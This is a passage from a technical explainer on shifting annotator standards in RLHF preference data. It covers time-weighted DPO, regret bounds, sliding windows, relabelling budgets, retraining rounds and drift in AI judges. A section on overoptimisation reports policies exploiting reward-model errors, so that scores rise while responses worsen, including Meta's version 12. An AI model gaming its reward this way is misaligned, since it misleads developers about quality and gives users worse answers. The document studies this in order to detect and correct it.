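r(response) = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The developer can therefore replace the scores in the loss with the policy's probabilities.

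The age weight multiplies each label's loss and doesn't depend on where the scores come from. Son and colleagues derive the weighted loss for a reward model first and then convert it for a policy. A developer can use the same weights to train a separate reward model, although the paper's language-model experiments tested only policies.

### What the weights do

Suppose annotators label the same number of pairs in each of 100 steps, and their standard changed 20 steps ago. Without weighting, labels made under the new standard have 20% of the influence on the loss. With g at 0.95, their share is

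(1 − 0.95^20) / (1 − 0.95^100) = 0.65

In the running example, unweighted training would blend the early and late probabilities of preferring response A into 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 0.57, so A would still win. Weighted training would give 0.47, so B would win, although by less than it should under the new standard.

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which makes an estimate noisier. The effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With g at 0.95, the 100 steps have an effective sample size of about 38 steps. The table also shows a sliding window, which gives full weight to recent labels and drops the rest.

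| Weighting | Influence of labels made after the change | Learned P(A preferred) | Effective sample, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.57 | 100 |
| g = 0.98 | 38% | 0.53 | 76 |
| g = 0.95 | 65% | 0.47 | 38 |
| g = 0.90 | 88% | 0.41 | 19 |
| Window of 40 steps | 50% | 0.50 | 40 |
| Window of 20 steps | 100% | 0.38 | 20 |

These figures assume that the developer collects the same number of labels at each step. If it collected half as many in each of the last 20 steps, the new standard's share at g = 0.95 would fall from 65% to 48%, and A would win again.

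### The variation budget and the regret bound

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly the method can do. Their proof allows standards to change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total change is at most a known number, B, called the variation budget. The total change is the sum of the distances between each θ_t and the next, where θ_t is the list of weights that describes the standard at step t.

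If the weight of warmth rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the standard uses a budget of 0.5, whether the rise takes a day or a year. If the weight then falls back to 0.25, the total budget used is 1.0, even though the final standard is the same as the original.

The theory also supplies a discount. For d features and T steps, it is

g = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

With two features, 100 steps and a budget of 0.5, g is 1 − √(0.5 / 200) = 0.95. If standards change more over the same number of steps, g should be lower so that older labels lose weight faster.

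The guarantee concerns regret, which is the expected score of the best policy under the present standard minus the expected score of the trained policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on regret is

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of labels. Four times as much change doubles the bound, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods for data without drift have a bound that shrinks with n^(−1/2), so they need only four times as many.

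The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The policy's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, which is much simpler than a language model that learns its own features.
- The features and their weights are bounded, and each standard corresponds to one set of weights.
- The starting model's responses vary in every feature, so the labels can show how much each one counts.
- Every step has a similar number of labels.
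- The developer knows the variation budget.

Because each step has a similar number of labels, n can grow only if the record covers more steps. The bound therefore improves when the developer collects labels for longer without using up more of the budget. If standards drift steadily, as rejections did on Chatbot Arena, the budget grows in proportion to the length of the record. The bound then gets worse as labels accumulate, the recommended discount stays the same, and old labels eventually stop being useful, however many there are.

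*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a learner that makes choices one at a time and discounts old feedback. When the total change is fixed and the standard drifts, the bound on the learner's average regret shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of rounds, the same rate as NS-DPO's bound. It shrinks faster, as one over the cube root, if the standard changes in a few jumps.

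### Tests with simulated drift

No public set of preference labels appears to have a known shift, so Son and colleagues made their own. They assigned existing prompts and responses to 100 time steps and switched the source of the labels partway through. They then trained Llama-2-7B on these labels and measured how often, on new pairs, the policy gave the higher implied score to the response preferred under the final standard.

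One dataset used survey questions about global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first 33 steps, shifted gradually towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and then followed that country's opinion for the remaining steps. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of new pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for unweighted training. Son and colleagues put the largest difference at nearly 10 percentage points.

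Another dataset used prompts from a collection of potentially harmful requests, with early labels favouring the more helpful response and late ones favouring the safer response. NS-DPO beat unweighted DPO by more than 10 points when the change was gradual, and by as much as 20 when it was sudden, came close to the end and reversed most labels. Unweighted training did badly in those late, sudden cases because few labels reflected the new standard.

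In a test where the standard stayed the same, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Its weighting reduces the effective sample size, which might matter more to a developer with fewer labels.

In the survey experiment, adding the date to the prompt did about as well as training without dates. In principle, a model given the date could learn both standards and apply the latest one, since early and late labels would no longer conflict. Another way of supplying the date might work better, but a developer shouldn't assume that putting it in the prompt will be enough.

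### Why real drift may be harder

The simulated shifts were very large. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well when the change reversed 70% or fewer of the labels. In the earlier illustration of how much of a policy's gains survive, the milder change in weighting reversed 13% of pairs and the larger one 36%. Age weighting may therefore add little when annotators change their priorities moderately. It is more likely to help when a new rule, such as a safety guideline, reverses most verdicts on a topic.

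The labels also came from other models or from survey probabilities. On UltraFeedback, two reward models supplied the labels before and after the switch, and on the harmful requests, two outputs of one reward model supplied them. Real annotators are less consistent than a reward model. Their standards also tend to change along with the prompts and responses, whereas the simulations assigned pairs to dates at random, so in a real project, giving recent labels more weight also gives recent topics more weight.

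The discount requires a guess about the drift. For the harmful requests, Son and colleagues calculated g from the date of the simulated change, c:

g = 1 − log(100) / (100 − c)

If the change came at step 66, g was 0.86, which gave labels from before the change less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A developer who hasn't recorded when the guidelines changed would have to estimate the date. The exact value of g may matter less than this suggests, since accuracy in a smaller test with eight features stayed above 80% for values between 0.5 and 0.97.

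Developers can also choose g by training a model with each of several values and testing the models on recent labels held out from training. With 2,000 such labels, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point. That is precise enough to detect the gaps in the simulations, but it may not show which of two similar discounts is better.

Recent labels may also be worse than older ones. If annotators favour short answers because they are tired, NS-DPO will learn that preference faster than ordinary training would. Checking the model on recent labels won't reveal the mistake, because tired annotators made those labels too. When the early standard is right, the developer can centre the weights on an earlier date, so that they fall with distance from that date in both directions. Son and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

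### Sliding windows

A sliding window suits a sudden change with a known date. In the table of weights, a window of exactly 20 steps recovers the new preference of 0.38, while a discount with almost the same effective sample size, g = 0.90, gives 0.41. A window of 40 steps mixes both standards equally and leaves A and B tied.

Son and colleagues compared the two approaches in their eight-feature test, where the standard was stable for the last third of the record. A window covering that third eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but took more training steps. A window of only 10 steps also reached a similar result, but more slowly because it used less data. Windows longer than the stable third included conflicting labels and gave less accurate results. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting.

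More careful tuning doesn't solve the problem of choosing a window. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) analyses a standard window-based learner on problems with at most one change, and shows that no fixed window length achieves the best possible rate of improvement across all of them. A short window continually discards useful information, while a long one retains misleading information after a change. A developer with a finished set of labels has an advantage over that learner, because the dates of guideline changes and the tests on anchor pairs can suggest where to cut the data.

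Windows and discounts also describe the recent past, but people will use the policy in the future. With g at 0.95, the weighted average label is about 18 steps older than the newest one. If standards drift steadily, the reward model is out of date by about that much when training ends and falls further behind afterwards. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that both methods become significantly biased when used to estimate a policy's value in the distant future.

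### Forgetting only what has changed

Windows and discounts treat every old label as equally outdated. If annotators now care more about warmth but judge accuracy as before, old labels still contain good evidence about accuracy. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue that most preference changes are partial in this way, so forgetting everything at the same rate wastes data.

PEARL chooses among responses from 21 language models for each user and learns from the user's rating of the chosen response. It tracks the usual size of its prediction errors for that user. When an error is larger than usual, PEARL lowers its confidence only for the combination of features involved and tries more varied responses there.

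The test used the ratings of 1,500 PRISM users and simulated a change by reversing some users' preferences. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that kept learning but always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. It beat sliding-window and discounted learning by 3 to 10 points. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for random choice. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL did about as well as the system that always chose the highest predicted rating.

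PEARL needs a new rating after every choice, so it can't repair a fixed set of labels. But a developer can apply the same idea to the Bradley-Terry regression that allows each weight to change in the later period. If the tests show that only the weight of warmth changed, the developer can estimate one weight for accuracy from all the labels and separate early and late weights for warmth. In the 100-step example, every step contributes to the estimate for accuracy, while the late weight for warmth depends mainly on the last 20 steps. If the weight of accuracy changed too, the estimates of both late weights would be wrong.

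*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends this approach to qualities that a model learns for itself. The developer trains a small set of scoring functions on a large early dataset, and each annotator's reward model is a weighted sum of those functions. When standards change, the scoring functions stay fixed. New participants judge a small selection of the original comparisons, and the developer estimates only these participants' weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights.

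The demonstration used simulated annotators with values meant to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so it doesn't show how well the method would follow real annotators. The method also can't represent everything annotators might come to value, because the early labels determine its scoring functions. If no early annotator cared whether a response included a caveat, there may be no function that detects caveats. In that case, putting new weights on the old functions would miss the change if annotators later started to care about caveats.

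## Collecting new labels

Recalibration works only if the old labels contain the information needed to apply the new standard. If they don't, the developer needs new human judgements. The developer also needs them when a quality such as warmth has gained weight and there are too few recent labels to estimate by how much.

The policy may also have begun to produce responses unlike any in the old data. Annotators have not applied their standard to such responses, even if that standard is the same. A uniform change in severity needs the fewest new labels, because rescaling can correct it once annotators have rated the anchor set again.

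### Old pairs and new responses

Annotators can relabel old pairs or label new responses. Relabelling old pairs, as with the anchor set, isolates the change in judging. Labels on the current policy's responses are more useful for training, but they reflect changes in both the standard and the responses.

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 72% of the early labels on held-out old pairs, 68% of the late labels on the same pairs, and 61% of the late labels on the current policy's responses. The change in judging accounts for 4 points of the drop and the new responses for the other 7. A developer who bought late labels only for the new responses would see an 11-point drop but couldn't tell how much came from each cause.

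*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cautions that a reward model's agreement with a fixed set of labels does not show that its preferences will be reliable on responses a policy generates later.

If the drop comes mostly from the responses, the developer may be able to do some of the repair without new human labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights existing comparisons to better represent what the current policy produces. In tests on chat and summaries, the resulting policies had higher win rates than policies trained the ordinary way or with a reward model retrained on synthetic labels for the new responses. But reweighting keeps the early annotators' judgments, so it can't correct a shift in standards.

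### Retraining in rounds

Laboratories have collected labels in rounds for years, mainly to keep up with the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue stories in a given style. Annotators chose the best of four responses. For some runs, the researchers collected labels throughout training, following a schedule that set how many they needed before episode n:

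labels needed = L₀ + (L − L₀) × [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

L₀ is the number of labels at the start, L the final number and N the total number of episodes (two million). Under the schedule, three quarters of the additional labels are due by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the annotators fell behind.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times as labels accumulated. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new scoring layer and trained once on all the labels collected so far. The first labels therefore influenced all 20 reward models.

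For summaries in the TL;DR dataset, annotators preferred the policy trained on continuously collected labels 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's responses. For the style tasks, the two approaches were about equally good. Five annotators answered each query in a 5% subset, which measured agreement between people but not change over time.

In 2022, Anthropic used a similar loop, which it called iterated online RLHF. Its reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. Anthropic therefore asked crowd workers to compare responses from its best policies, mixed the new labels with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

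Crowd workers clearly preferred the policies from this process, but those policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic then ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from earlier models. The other used the same number, with a third from those models, a third from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third from the online policies. Crowd workers again preferred the policy with the online data, so its advantage did not come merely from more labels.

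Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of labels on the earliest kind of response, 70% on the selected ones and 67% on the online ones. Like Meta with Llama 2, Anthropic attributed the decline to better responses being harder to tell apart. Again, the rounds included no test that could rule out a change in annotators' standards.

### What laboratories report now

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account. It describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta developed from January 2024 to April 2025. For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare responses by how engaging they were, retrained its reward models on the growing pool of labels, and updated the policy. The table shows how well successive reward models predicted labels on saved conversations from four batches.

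| Latest batch in training | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost 15 points on labels collected less than a month later. Memorisation could explain part of the gap if any of the tested pairs were also in the training data. Adding new batches restored accuracy without reducing it on old ones, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches were compatible. They credit Meta's decision to change its annotation guidelines as little as possible.

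The table is good evidence that pooling did no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the annotators' standard stayed the same. Each batch contained different conversations, so a reward model could learn one standard for older kinds of response and another for newer ones, and score well on both. Relabelling some September pairs in December would have tested whether the standard had changed.

Other laboratories rely less on new human labels. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality examples relabelled by other reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality examples labelled partly from human preferences. Cohere repeatedly generated responses with its newest models, scored them with its reward model and trained on the results. This updates the responses but not the standard for judging them, which is still whatever the reward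 models have learned.

NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on existing public preference data. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a fixed preference dataset and frozen before policy training began. Either approach makes the date of the labels especially important, because no later step updates the standard.

These accounts may not be typical. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, so laboratories may test for shifts in standards without publishing the results.

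### Overoptimisation across rounds

With repeated training, a policy can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its responses get worse. This is called overoptimisation, and new labels on the policy's latest responses are meant to correct it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well collecting new labels works over four rounds. In each round, they used a reward model with seven billion parameters, in place of human annotators, to label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and used its scores to train a policy with 410 million parameters.

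Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best policies. Sampling from all rounds to keep the dataset the same size did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, so the advantage of pooling seems to come mainly from the larger number of labels. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained with every method.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

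The simulated annotator's standard never changed, so every old label was still correct. If the standard had changed just before the fourth round, three quarters of the pooled labels would have reflected the old one, and training on only the newest labels might have worked better. Restarting the policy may be a safer choice than pooling labels when standards change, because a policy trained on an outdated reward model can carry outdated behavior into the next round, but the study did not test this.

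Meta's version 12 is an example of overoptimisation in a real product. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released it to a test group, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

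### A relabelling procedure

A developer who suspects a shift can limit the cost by testing before relabelling:

1. Annotators working to the chosen standard relabel the anchor set.
2. The developer tests whether weighting or meaning has changed, and stops if the differences look like ordinary inconsistency.
3. Annotators relabel the old pairs most likely to have flipped, along with a random sample of the others.
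4. The developer replaces the early labels on those pairs, adds labels for current responses and trains a new reward model.
5. The developer compares the old and new reward models on late labels that neither has seen.

The tests in step 2 can help the developer choose which pairs to relabel in step 3. Suppose the weight of warmth rose from 0.25 to 0.75 while the weight of accuracy stayed at 1. The preferred response then changes in pairs where one response's lead in accuracy is between 0.25 and 0.75 times the other's lead in warmth. To find these pairs, the developer can have a fixed language model score the responses in every old pair for warmth and accuracy. For a change in meaning, the candidates might be all pairs in which one response lacks a caveat. For a new safety guideline, the candidates are the pairs on the topics it covers.

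In step 4, each pair should keep the same total weight in training. Otherwise, a pair with three new judgements would count three times as much as a pair with a single old label, and the reward model would learn too much from the kind of pair the developer chose to relabel.

Step 5 needs several judgements per pair because testing on single labels can nearly hide an improvement. Nie and colleagues collected three judgements for each pair in one experiment. When they tested on one randomly chosen label per pair, their main type of reward model scored 59.0% before training and between 58.9% and 60.2% after it. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%.

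The developer also needs pairs on which annotators disagree, because these tend to be the close pairs, whose labels reverse first when annotators change how they weight their criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three annotators, this rule removes every pair with a two-to-one vote and much of the evidence of a shift. The developer can report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided pairs.

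### Why uncertain pairs give a biased estimate

Relabelling the pairs that are hardest for a reward model is an efficient way to improve it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar method over eight rounds in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They tested each reward model on pairs that people had checked, then looked for similar pairs in a larger pool. They retrieved eight pairs for each wrong prediction, four for a correct prediction if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one if that probability was 0.9. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide.

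Relabelling only pairs on which annotators are closely split would give a misleading estimate of how far their standard had moved. If annotators prefer one response 55% of the time, two independent judgements of the pair differ 49.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% if they prefer it 95% of the time. A developer who relabelled only pairs with a 55% preference would therefore see about half the labels change even if the standard had stayed the same.

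The estimate of the reward model's uncertainty can also be too low. A new safety guideline may reverse verdicts that the model predicts with confidence, such as a preference for complete instructions. A search for uncertain pairs would miss these reversals.

A random sample of the remaining pairs solves both problems. The developer calculates the rate of change separately for the selected pairs and the sample, then weights each rate by the share of the pool that its pairs represent. Repeated judgements of the same pairs within the late period show how much of each rate is ordinary inconsistency.

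### A budget for 10,000 old pairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of $2–5 per human comparison. The budget below assumes $3 per judgement and three judgements per pair, except in the anchor set, where 65 pairs get ten each. That is enough to detect a 7-point shift, according to the earlier sample-size calculation.

| Purpose | Pairs | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
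| Anchor set | 65 | 650 | $1,950 |
| Old pairs most likely to have flipped | 2,000 | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| Random sample of the other 8,000 | 500 | 1,500 | $4,500 |
| New pairs for testing the reward models | 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | 3,565 | 11,150 | $33,450 |

Suppose the new standard reverses the majority preference on 1,300 of the 10,000 pairs, or 13%, as in the milder change in weighting considered earlier. Suppose also that 780 of these are among the 2,000 selected pairs. The rate is then 39% in the selected pairs and 6.5% in the rest, so the estimate for the whole pool is

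0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 6.5% = 13%

with a standard error of about 0.9 points from sampling. The selected pairs alone would have suggested a shift three times as large.

This plan corrects about 810 outdated labels, including some 30 in the random sample, and leaves about 490. Relabelling 2,500 pairs at random would cost the same and correct about 325. Relabelling all 10,000 would cost $90,000, not counting the anchor set and test pairs. The developer can also use the random sample to check its prediction of which pairs flipped. If the prediction were no better than chance, the random sample and the selected pairs would have the same rate of flipped labels.

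These figures are based on the assumption that the majority of three judgements is correct. If annotators prefer one response in a pair 62% of the time, the majority of three will pick the other response about 32% of the time. The developer should therefore train on all three judgements, each with a third of the pair's weight, instead of only the majority verdict.

If the old and new reward models disagree on 15% of the 1,000 test pairs, the developer can reliably detect a difference in accuracy only if it is at least about 3.5 points. The budget does not include training labels for the current policy's responses.

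Buying so few labels separately may be difficult. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small, and says that labels arrive over six weeks and that vendors schedule some kinds of work weeks in advance. He adds that teams often discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. It is more practical to reserve part of an existing contract for relabelling, and to start once the annotators have settled into the task.

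### Changing the written rules instead

When a guideline changes, a developer can sometimes change an AI judge's rule instead of collecting thousands of new labels. In 2024, OpenAI described rule-based rewards for safety training. A language model checked whether short statements about each response were true, such as that it contained an apology or judged the user, and a weighted sum of the results became part of the reward. After a policy change, the developer could rewrite the statements and refit the weights on a small set of examples.

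Newer reward models often write out criteria before giving a verdict. The one in *Each Prompt Matters*, for example, generates a rubric and an evaluation first. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a judge to propose its own rubric, using a teacher that receives criteria written by experts. The trained judge receives only the instruction and the two responses, so changes to the experts' criteria would not affect it until the developer retrained it. If a judge receives the rubric as input, an edit takes effect immediately.

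A judge can still misapply a clearer rule. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports that revising a guideline written for people raised a language model's F1 score from 0.36 to 0.58. F1 penalizes both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1. The revision cost less than retraining the model, but many errors remained.

People still have to check whether an AI judge applies the rule as intended, which they can do by labelling anchor pairs under the same rubric. They also have to decide how much each criterion counts and whether the trained policy's responses are really better. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model in a small blind test. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained policy 63.3% of the time and the starting model 13.3%. For human annotators,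 the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People gave more ties, so the AI verdicts alone would have made the difference look more clear-cut.

### When the AI judge changes

An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its provider can replace it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and compared five older models with their successors. The average score changed significantly every time:

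| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

Changes in how the hosted platform served the models may have contributed. The provider also withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model scored none of the English essays in the second part.

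An anchor set works for AI judges too. Scoring 20 essays with both versions of a judge detected four of the five changes with at least 86% probability, while detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Calibrating each version against human scores on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average. The judges were still inaccurate, though, as subtracting each one's average bias only reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 160.

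These are mainly changes in severity, which would cancel out if the judge compared two responses. The correlation between Claude Sonnet's scores and human scores barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, from 0.51 to 0.53, even though Sonnet's scores dropped a lot. But two versions can match human judgments equally well and still disagree about particular pairs, so a developer who collects AI preference labels needs to run both versions on anchor pairs.

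Rewording the rubric can also shift the scores. When Sunkavalli paraphrased it, the judges' ranking from most lenient to most severe stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A developer should treat an edited rubric as the start of a new period, even if the edit was only meant to clarify it.

AI judges have the large advantage of being cheap. The study's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so a single short verdict on each of 10,000 old pairs would cost about $42 at the same rate. As long as both versions of the judge are available, the developer can relabel the whole pool instead of guessing which pairs have flipped. If the judge is a model with published weights, keeping a copy ensures that the old version stays available.

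### How re-collection goes wrong

New labels can leave the cause of a shift unclear if the developer changes too much at once. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a common practice in which annotators who join midway label documents with known answers. If they disagree with those answers too often, the project retrains them or, preferably, refines the guidelines. Refining the guidelines at that point changes them at the same time as the group of annotators. Retraining can teach newcomers an outdated standard if the known answers predate the shift.

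After version 12 overused emoji, Meta adjusted its annotation guidelines and its data mix together, and emoji use fell in later versions. Because both changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much the new guidelines contributed.

| Failure | Sign | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and annotators change together | Labels jump on one date, and nobody worked under both guidelines | Have the existing annotators use the new guidelines before newcomers join |
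| The periods do not overlap | No pair has labels from both periods | Save old pairs and relabel some in every period |
| Annotators recognise the anchors | They answer anchors faster and agree on them more than on similar pairs | Limit repeats and replace some anchors each period |
| Anchors enter the training data | The reward model is much more accurate on anchors than on other held-out pairs | Exclude the anchor prompts and responses from all training data |

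Anchors are especially misleading when annotators recognise them, because repeating remembered answers makes the annotators' standard look stable even if it has changed. To keep periods comparable when replacing anchors, the developer can have annotators judge both the old and new anchors for one period before retiring the old ones.
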